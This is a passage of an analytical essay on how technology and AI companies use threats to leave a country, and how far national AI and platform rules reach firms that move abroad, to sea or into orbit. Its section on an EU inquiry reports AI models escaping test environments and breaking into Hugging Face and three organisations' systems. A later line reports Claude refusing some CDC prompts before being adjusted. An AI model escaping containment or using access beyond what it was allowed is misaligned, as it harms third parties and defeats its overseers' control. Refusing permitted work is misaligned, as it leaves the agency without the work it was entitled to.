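Spain passed a law in 2014 that made news aggregators pay publishers for showing extracts of their articles, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, so Google had little direct profit to lose by leaving, while paying would have encouraged other countries to ask for the same. Google closed the service there in December 2014, just before the law took effect. Spain kept the compulsory fee for almost seven years, until it implemented a new EU copyright directive in 2021 and let publishers negotiate for themselves. Google News returned the following June. The closure may have contributed to the change, but it did not bring it about quickly.

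The closure of Google News in Spain also hurt some of the publishers that legislators had wanted to help. In a 2021 paper, the economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. They estimated that the closure cut users' total news reading by about 20% and their visits to publishers' own pages by about 10%, with most of the loss falling on small publishers.

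Australia did better in a similar dispute, at least for a few years. Its News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let an arbitrator decide what a platform should pay publishers. Google said in January that it might withdraw its search engine from the country. Prime Minister Scott Morrison answered that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft offered Bing as a substitute. Google, which had threatened to give up its main business in Australia, signed deals with publishers. Facebook only had to give up news, and it did block news that February, also taking down the pages of some health and emergency services.

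The block lasted about a week. The government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before applying the code to it, and to allow more time for mediation. Facebook restored news and signed deals too. Publishers got money, and the platforms avoided a precedent of an arbitrator setting the price. Chung's comparison of the block to a sovereign's veto leaves out how much Facebook ended up paying.

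The arrangement depended on the platforms' willingness to keep carrying news. Meta declined to renew its deals in 2024, and under the code it could avoid having to pay by removing news again. Parliament closed that loophole on 20 August 2026. According to Reuters' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*, the new law charges social media and search companies 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue unless they make deals with at least eight publishers. It applies to companies with more than A$250 million of such revenue, including Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. Each dollar they spend on deals reduces the levy by A$1.50 if the publisher is large and by A$2 if it is smaller.

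A company with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, which it could offset in full by spending A$16.7 million on deals with large publishers or A$12.5 million on deals with small ones. ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* reports that the government expects either A$200–250 million a year in deals or A$350–400 million in levies. Meta has called the scheme a "discriminatory tax".

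The levy applies whether or not a platform carries news. Facebook could escape the old code by giving up whatever it earned from news, but to escape the levy it would have to give up most of its Australian advertising. Hamit (2026) notes in *Australia passes law pushing digital platforms to pay news publishers* that deals count only if a platform completes them before its financial reporting period ends, so Meta can't use long negotiations to put off paying.

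Canada's Online News Act of 2023 followed the first Australian model, and both Google and Meta said they would remove news from their services. Google settled that November for C$100 million a year. Officials had earlier estimated that it would owe about C$172 million, so the threat seems to have reduced what it paid. The media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) reports in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* that the deal exempts Google from the law and expires in 2029.

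Meta carried out its threat in August 2023, when it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram, and it was still doing so in late November 2026. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a research project that was already collecting Facebook data when the block began. Engagement with the Facebook pages of national news outlets fell by about 64%, and with those of local outlets by about 85%. Nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months. Activity in political groups on Facebook hardly changed. Some members posted screenshots of articles instead of links, and these got about as much engagement as the links had.

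Those figures measure activity on Facebook, so they don't show how much less news Canadians read overall. Some readers presumably went straight to news sites, and many outlets have since turned to YouTube and TikTok. But the figures suggest that Meta lost little by withdrawing news, because people kept using Facebook to talk about politics. They also show that local outlets lost the most, as small publishers had in Spain.

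Broadcasters see a contradiction in Meta's claim that news is worth little to its platforms. *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the head of the broadcasters' association, who suspected in October that new terms would let Meta use publishers' websites for its own commercial purposes. Meta denied that the terms gave it any new right to do so. However, it buys news for its AI products in other countries, so news may be worth more to it now than in 2023.

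For a long time neither side gave way. In January, Osman and Patriquin reported in *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (2026) that the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the law. The government was still open to an agreement with Meta, according to *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news* (The Canadian Press, 2026), and the United States had by then listed the law as a trade irritant. In November, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that trade talks with Washington would "very likely" settle the matter. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) interprets her statement as a pressure tactic.

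Politico then reported that a deal had been close before the trade talks collapsed in August. Meta would bring back news, seek commercial deals with publishers of its choice, and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. In return it would get an exemption while paying far less than Google's C$100 million. HeadTopics' *Canada Blocks Meta News Deal Talk Amid Trade Tensions* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the talks. If Canada accepts those terms, Meta will have won, but three years of blocking news were not enough to win the exemption. American pressure raises L in the model, because Canada must now consider its trade with the United States as well as news on Facebook.

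### Encrypted services in Britain and Canada

Apple's dispute with Britain went differently, because withdrawing a security feature gave the government much of what it wanted. The feature, Advanced Data Protection, is an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups, photos and notes on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the government had secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. That February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain.

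IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that these users' backups now have only standard protection, so Apple holds the keys and can answer lawful requests. Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. In terms of the model, the government had little reason to fear this exit, because the loss fell on users who wanted stronger security, and investigators gained access they would not otherwise have had.

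But the order reportedly covered users outside Britain too, and Apple could not satisfy that part by withdrawing a feature from British customers. The American government helped with that part. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal summarises the public record in its judgment of 19 November (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In July 2025 British officials told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down because the US vice president was annoyed. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand. In October the newspaper reported a new order, and British officials told it that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order.

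The second order reportedly applies only to users in Britain, so Britain seems to have conceded only on foreign users, whom the American government wanted to protect. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general on the dispute but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

Apple went back to the tribunal in July 2026. The government argued that even confirming the notice's existence would harm national security. The tribunal rejected this argument and confirmed that Apple had received the notice, but has not yet decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that on 21 November new British users still could not turn the setting on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off,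 but Apple had set no deadline. A government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

Meta has since used Apple's withdrawal as a model in Canada. Bill C-22, which passed the House of Commons in June 2026, would let ministers secretly order companies to build ways for police to access communications. At a later Senate hearing, Curran said Meta would have to "consider" withdrawing services, according to TechRadar's *Meta warns it may pull encrypted services from Canada*. The government has added a ban on orders that would create a "systemic vulnerability", but companies say the definition is too vague to protect them. The Senate committee was still considering amendments when the companies testified.

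Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill* reported similar warnings in June. Signal's threat is the easiest to believe. Strong encryption is the main purpose of its app, so weakening it for Canada could make users everywhere lose trust in it, and Canadians are a small share of its users. Losing WhatsApp would hurt Canada more because it matters more to Canadians, but Meta has been more careful about saying what it would do.

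Tailscale, which sells encrypted networking to businesses, is Canadian, so it could not escape the law just by dropping its Canadian customers. About 40% of its more than 300 employees are in Canada. Its chief executive told the senators that it was exploring how to relocate parts of its operations, according to HeadTopics' *Tech Giants Warn Ottawa Signal Meta Threaten Exit Over Bill C-22*. He also suggested selling or licensing its technology to foreign companies and dropping its Canadian branding. For a firm like this, a rule in the home state can affect sales in every country, which makes relocation worth considering despite the expense.

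### OpenAI's threats and Europe's delayed AI products

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply, but that if it could not, "we'll cease operating". Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) reports that within days, on 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

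His original remark was conditional, and he may have meant only that some requirements would be technically impossible to meet. As a threat, it was weak for the reason described in the model. A company that wanted to become the world's main supplier of AI could hardly leave the EU, a market of about 450 million people, to its competitors.

OpenAI got some of what it wanted by other means. The draft at the time would have classed systems such as GPT-4 as high risk, which OpenAI opposed. The final Act of 2024 instead gave general-purpose models their own, mostly lighter, duties. OpenAI had lobbied for a change of this kind, but so had the French and German governments, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered. OpenAI still operates in the EU, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice that Meta refused to sign.

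The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining OpenAI's plan to turn a business controlled by a non-profit into a more conventional company. About $19 billion of investment depended on the restructuring, according to Outlook Business. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California for another part of the United States as a "last-ditch" option, as SFist (2025) recounts. OpenAI denied the story and said it had "no plans to leave". Bisnow pointed out that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices.

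Moving would have been disruptive, and OpenAI would still have been under the authority of Delaware's attorney general because it was incorporated there. But the sum at stake was large enough that executives could plausibly have discussed moving. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a revised plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had obtained concessions on safety and on the charity's assets. He also said he had obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, so he evidently valued its presence. Nothing public shows that the talk of leaving got OpenAI better terms, and it remains based in San Francisco.

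AI companies have more often delayed products in Europe than threatened to leave it. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back some AI features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, then released them on European iPhones in April 2025. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 over the use of people's posts for training, then launched a limited version in March 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, still denied companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image-handling abilities directly.

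Delaying a launch costs a company much less than leaving, since it keeps its existing customers and can launch later. Delay may also put some pressure on regulators if people complain about missing out. But a late launch is poor evidence of the burden a rule imposes, because companies release products in stages for many reasons. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, and legal concerns were only one of six groups of reasons, along with others such as expense and poor performance. The European delays also mostly involved privacy and competition laws, so they provide little evidence of what the AI Act itself has kept out of Europe.

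A regulator can also force a company to withdraw. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy is a much smaller market than the EU as a whole, but the changes required little of OpenAI, and refusing them would probably have led to trouble with other European regulators.

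### Do strict rules really drive companies away?

Individual threats don't show how many companies quietly go elsewhere. Initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raised money by selling digital tokens over the internet, provided some of the best conditions for finding out. An issuer needed no factory and few local staff, so it could choose almost any country as its legal home.

In a July 2017 report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens of a project called the DAO were securities. Its reasoning could have brought many other token sales under American securities law. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted the token sales launched each month from 2014 to 2021 in eight world regions. They then compared the change in Europe after the report with the change elsewhere in the same months, which removes the effect of changes common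 to every region. They estimate that Europe gained about 14 extra launches a month, compared with an earlier average of 2.6. Without Switzerland, Malta and other popular locations for crypto companies, the estimate is 5.7.

The headline figure probably overstates the shift. Europe had 109 launches before the report and 1,008 after it, while the rest of the world went from 145 to 1,014, so Europe's share rose from 43% to 50%. Europe also started with many more launches than the average region, so a worldwide boom would have added more there even if nobody had moved. If European launches had grown at the same rate as those elsewhere, there would have been about 14 a month after the report, four or five fewer than the actual figure of nearly 19. Sharma and colleagues still found a clear European increase in models based on proportional growth, so the direction of the change seems fairly secure.

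It is less clear that the extra issuers came from the United States. When the researchers repeated the calculation with North America as the affected region, they found that launches there rose slightly, by about 1.3 a month, rather than fell. Some European countries were also making themselves more attractive to crypto companies at the time, with clearer guidance or new laws. The researchers accept that they cannot establish cause, partly because they have only eight regions to compare. They also recorded a project's registered legal home where they could, so a project could count as European while its founders stayed in California. Much of what they measured may be existing companies changing their legal home, or new companies choosing one, rather than companies relocating. They do cite earlier research by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, which found that restrictions in one country were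 followed by short-run increases in token sales elsewhere.

Industries with plants and workers seem to move much less. In 2017 the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed research on whether environmental rules drive business to countries with weaker ones. They found some adverse effects on trade, jobs and where plants were located, especially in energy-intensive industries, but the effects were generally small. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers mattered more to where companies produced. A frontier AI developer falls somewhere between a token issuer and a steelworks in how easily it can move. It can send software anywhere in seconds, but it needs large data centres and staff with scarce skills to build that software, and American law would complicate a move out of the United States.

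### Would regulation push AI development abroad?

One of the most common objections to AI regulation is now that it would drive the industry abroad. If one country makes its developers test their models more thoroughly, the argument goes, investment and talent will go to a country that does not. The first country would lose both the industry and any say over how the technology develops, and the models would be no safer. In a related argument, US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

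In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting policy, in which a country gives up safety rules to win a race. He rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained this way will last, that regulation slows innovation a lot, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. If every country reasons this way, each removes its own safeguards for fear of the others, and all end up less safe.

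Against the first assumption, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A government that gives up its rules may therefore gain only a few months' advantage. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a lasting monopoly, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a few months could matter a great deal, for example because the leading country could use its best models to speed up its own research. Fast imitation also creates a problem for a country that regulates alone, since developers elsewhere will soon have models as dangerous as the ones it restrained. He answers that many safeguards work regardless of who built the model. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon with any model's help.

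Abiri's case against the second assumption is mixed. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. Yet the United States attracts far more private AI investment than the EU, which has stricter rules. Regulation may not be the cause, since the United States also has more venture capital and the largest cloud companies, but the gap counts against a general claim that investment follows regulation. Abiri also cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which supports his case in finding that regulation usually does little harm to competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But they also found that the gains from this innovation did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that companies can usually bear the cost of regulation than the claim that regulation pays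 for itself.

The third assumption matters most to Abiri, because he thinks the race itself produces the danger. Fewer safeguards would mean more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. On this view, a government that weakens its rules to keep a developer makes itself less secure. The benefit of the rule, B in the model, is then much larger than governments tend to assume, so a threat to leave should influence them less.

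How much a rule encourages developers to move also depends on what it regulates. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a French developer that relocated to Texas would still have to comply to sell to French customers. A law that limited how models could be trained within a country, regardless of who bought them, would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, because they could train abroad and keep serving the same customers.

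## Which laws still reach a company that moves abroad, to sea or into orbit?

A company can move its legal seat, its offices and its computers, but its customers mostly don't move with it. Many AI rules depend on where the customers are, so moving can end some of the company's legal ties but not others.

Petrel, an invented British AI developer, has staff in London and servers in Wales, and sells a chatbot to people in Germany and Texas. As the home state, Britain can regulate everything Petrel does, and it can search the office, seize the servers or prosecute the directors. The EU and Texas can make rules for the chatbot but can seize little beyond a German bank account, so enforcement there depends mostly on Petrel wanting to keep selling in those markets.

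### A new legal seat, then servers abroad

Petrel's owners first re-domicile it by forming a Swiss company and transferring the business to it, leaving the staff in London. Switzerland becomes the home state, and its law now governs the company's shares, accounts and directors' duties. Britain keeps its authority over the London office and the Welsh servers, and may still tax Petrel's profits. In 1906 the House of Lords upheld British tax on De Beers, a diamond company registered in South Africa, because its directors took the main decisions in London, though tax treaties can now lead to a different result. The EU and Texas have the same authority over Petrel as before.

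Next, Petrel moves its servers to Malaysia. Malaysian officials can now inspect or seize the machines and regulate the data centre's use of power and water. British officials can no longer inspect or seize the machines, but the engineers who control them are still in London, and a British court can order those engineers to stop a training run or hand over data. The American CLOUD Act similarly covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States, as Mondaq explains in a briefing on orbital data centres. To escape British enforcement, Petrel would have to move its engineers and directors too, and their new country would then have the same power over them.

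### Rules that depend on where the users are

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so neither of Petrel's moves exempts it. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a web chatbot, a cloud service and an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A company can offer all of these without sending anyone to Europe.

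Withdrawing from the EU market might not be enough either. Article 2 of the EU AI Act also covers providers and users of AI systems abroad if the system's output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the kind of case legislators had in mind. For example, a German insurer might pay a contractor in Malaysia to assess its customers with Petrel's software and send back the results. Petrel would have sold nothing in Europe, but the Act could still apply to it. The recital limits this to output that someone intends for use in the EU, which would protect a company that did not know where its output would be used. Article 2 has no such limit, though, and a recital can only guide its interpretation.

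The separate duties for general-purpose models are easier to avoid, because they apply only to models placed on the EU market. The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude European use in their contracts.

American states use similar tests. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a product or service that Texans use. The Supreme Court has given states a good deal of freedom to pass such laws. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. In 2025 a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian company Shopify in California for putting tracking software on his phone. Moving from one state to another would not free Petrel from state AI laws, though Congress could still override them.

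Enforcing such rules is much harder against a company that has no presence in the country. The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from photographs it collected online. Privacy regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the EU and was not subject to European law. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that the company had ignored the European fines. The Dutch regulator has said it may try to hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which could at least make travel to Europe awkward for them.

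A company that wants European customers is in a weaker position than Clearview. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Petrel had worldwide revenue of €800 million, the maximum fine would be €24 million, even if only a tenth of that revenue came from Europe.

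### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules even in countries that do not require them, because following one standard is cheaper than following several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, it requires a large market and regulators who are able and willing to impose strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be hard to make one version of the product for Europe and another for everyone else. Foreign legislators may later copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs.

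Some parts of an AI product are easier to vary by country than others. Petrel could show German users an extra privacy notice, or switch off a feature for them, at little cost. Training a second model just for Germany would be very expensive, so a German rule about training or safety tests before release would probably affect users everywhere.

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) write in *Global AI Governance Overview* that OpenAI could not sell its services in the EU if it trained a model on a pirate website in Ukraine. They base this on the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary, so they overstate the legal duty. But under the preamble to the EU AI Act, every developer that sells in the EU should respect European copyright rules, wherever the training took place. A developer that follows this has to clean up the training data for all its customers.

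The effect is weakest where companies can offer a different product in Europe, as Meta did when it denied European companies direct use of Llama 4's image-handling abilities. American pressure may also weaken it. President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another of its technology laws, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

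The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also revises the Act itself. It acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected and softens a duty to make staff competent in using AI. But it bans AI systems intended to make fake nude images of real people and leaves the main tests in Article 2 unchanged.

### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 have raised the question of how far the Act covers work inside an AI company. In July OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that an error at Anthropic's testing partner had given Claude real internet access in what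 was meant to be a simulation.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests to leading AI companies on 24 August (Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

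The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or possibly in January. No formal investigation had begun by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still assessing the replies.

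Both companies sell in the EU, so it hardly matters that they are American. The dispute is about the research exclusion in Article 2(8), which covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to OpenAI's own report, a model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

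A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The second claim is hard to find in the Act's text. The exclusion for testing ends when a company releases a model or starts using it, and an escape is neither. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned product trials, so it does not fit an accident well.

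*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act could apply to a model before any customer sees it. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service for their own use in the EU. According to Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. The Act could therefore cover a model that a developer's European staff used for everyday coding.

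Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. But the argument depends on use in the EU, so it would not cover a model that only engineers in San Francisco used. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. California's frontier AI law avoids much of this difficulty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

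The Commission's case is probably strongest if a model involved in one of the breaches was already on sale in Europe, because its developer could not then rely on an exclusion for work done before release. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

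If the research exclusion is broad, a developer such as Petrel could escape regulation of its riskiest models without moving anything, by keeping them in-house and offering Europeans only less risky ones.

### Ships, platforms and HavenCo

Petrel could also put its servers on a ship. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it, and other countries generally may not board it. Many owners use a flag of convenience, registering their ships in a country with which they have little other connection because its taxes are low or its labour rules are light. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. In 1999 an international tribunal held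 that other countries cannot reject a ship's registration just because the link is weak.

A flag of convenience is a form of regulatory arbitrage that works well for taxes or crew wages but gives little protection against the laws of a country whose ports the ship needs. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers using American ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew. The AI Act works in much the same way, but sets conditions on access to customers rather than ports.

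A floating data centre would seldom need a port, but it would need fuel, spare parts, staff and a data connection. In the 1960s, pop radio stations broadcast to Britain from ships and old sea forts outside its waters. Parliament made it a crime in 1967 to supply them from Britain or advertise on them, and most had closed by the time the law took effect. A platform fixed to the seabed would have even less protection from national law than a ship, because coastal states now have jurisdiction over such structures up to 200 nautical miles out.

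One of those old forts was the site of the best-known attempt to put computers beyond the law. Roy Bates, who had run a pirate radio station, occupied a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast and in 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. In 1968 an English court decided that it had no jurisdiction over shots fired from the platform, which was then outside British waters. Britain extended its waters to twelve nautical miles in 1987, so the platform is now inside them. No country has recognised Sealand.

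In 2000 a group of entrepreneurs founded HavenCo to rent out servers on the platform. It would host almost anything except child pornography, spam and hacking. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, describes what went wrong. The company never got the fast connections it had advertised, and it had only about ten customers, mostly online casinos. A server on Sealand was also of limited use to customers whose homes, staff or bank accounts were within reach of the police elsewhere.

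HavenCo had trouble with its hosts as well. The Bates family, which ruled Sealand, would not let it stream films without the copyright holders' permission. Sealand had no copyright law, but the family apparently did not want to provoke Britain. After the co-founder Ryan Lackey left in 2002, the family took over the business, and he had no independent court to turn to. The site went offline in 2008. Grimmelmann's main point is that HavenCo needed the rule of law it was trying to escape, because nothing else could hold Sealand's rulers to their promises. Próspera's investors were better protected in this respect, because they could take Honduras to arbitration.

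### Foreign law by agreement

A host state can also agree to let foreign law apply on its soil. Estonia worried that an invasion or cyberattack could destroy its public records, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there. Under this arrangement, which governments call a data embassy, Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter Estonia's part of the building, much as they would at an embassy.

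In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea to companies. Some Saudi data centres could serve foreign customers under the law of the customers' own country, and that country's courts could issue binding orders to the operators. This would give a company like Petrel an exemption from Saudi law, but its servers would come under another state's law.

### Servers in orbit

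Petrel's last move is to replace its Malaysian servers with satellites, which it launches from Florida on a hired rocket. No country can claim territory in space, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 connects every satellite to at least one country:

- Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it.
- Article VII makes the launching states liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or launch site.
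- Article VIII gives the country that registers an object jurisdiction and control over it.

Governments have a financial reason to supervise the companies they let into space, because they can be liable for damage those companies cause. The Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over the country in 1978.

Switzerland now has to authorise and supervise Petrel's satellites. Switzerland and the United States would probably both count as launching states and would have to agree which of them registers the satellites. If Switzerland registers them, it has jurisdiction on board. Malaysia has lost all its authority. Britain can still give orders to the engineers in London, and the EU and Texas can regulate the chatbot as before. European data protection law, for instance, can apply to a company wherever it processes the data, according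 to Mondaq. Officials could no longer walk in and seize the machines, but a court could order the engineers to switch them off.

Companies cannot use flags of convenience as freely for satellites as for ships, because only a launching state may register a satellite. But a country can qualify by arranging a launch, so a company might still be able to choose between countries. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Muhammad Rabeet Ali, who warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which the choice of registry would determine which law governs the world's data. He proposes requiring a genuine link between countries and the satellites they register.

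The danger seems small for laws that depend on the user or the operator. It is greater for limits on training within a country, which a developer might avoid by training in orbit under a more lenient registry. The history of shipping suggests that Ali's remedy would do little unless countries also agreed on what counts as a genuine link.

A company still needs government permission to operate in orbit, as SpaceX's plans show. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved up to one million computing satellites for SpaceX's Starmind project. It rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Their concerns included collisions and debris. SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising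 them to their final orbits.

According to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*, the approval covers only backup radio links and the signals for tracking and controlling the satellites, which will communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by November 2040, or it could lose the authorisation. If it had only half in place at the 2038 deadline, it would have to add the remaining 500,000 in about two years, nearly 700 a day. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit now.

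SpaceX must also report twice a year on close approaches between its satellites and other objects. The FCC put off deciding how SpaceX may dispose of satellites above 600 kilometres because the company had not provided enough information, according to Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*.

Orbit lets a company avoid local government, because a satellite needs no land, zoning permission, cooling water or grid connection. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each of SpaceX's satellites would generate up to 250 kilowatts, so about 4,000 of them would match a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground. Avoiding local government could be a considerable advantage in the United States, where voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the November midterms, as CBS News'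 *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports. A city like Brownsville could not delay a satellite by suspending data centre permits. But rockets still need launch sites on the ground, such as Starbase.

National governments lose much less of their leverage. In the United States, a launch needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and American export controls can apply to the satellites and their chips. Money is also a constraint, as Head Topics reports that launch costs would have to fall to $200 per kilogram for orbital data centres to be financially viable. A company would therefore need lenders willing to wait for repayment, and those lenders would want a court that could enforce the debt.

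The satellites also have to exchange data with customers on the ground. Starlink had customers and about two dozen ground stations in Brazil, so the country could put pressure on the company even though it could not seize the satellites. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, froze Starlink's bank accounts in Brazil to secure fines he had imposed on Musk's social network X. He then ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink at first refused, but complied within days, after officials raised the possibility of revoking its licence.

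## Which state-like functions do frontier AI developers perform?

Brazil could pressure Starlink because the company needed a Brazilian licence and bank accounts. Governments can also depend on companies, when only a few supply something a government needs. Frontier AI developers are starting to become such suppliers, but the evidence that they do a state's work is much stronger for some functions than for others.

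### Rules and disputes

The evidence is strongest for rule-making. The large developers' usage policies list what customers may not do with their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that govern how their models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions override the user's. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, mostly explains values and priorities but also contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

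Users usually have no chance to break these rules, because the model has learned to refuse the request, whereas a driver can break a speed limit and be fined later. The company that writes a rule also applies it and grants exceptions. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

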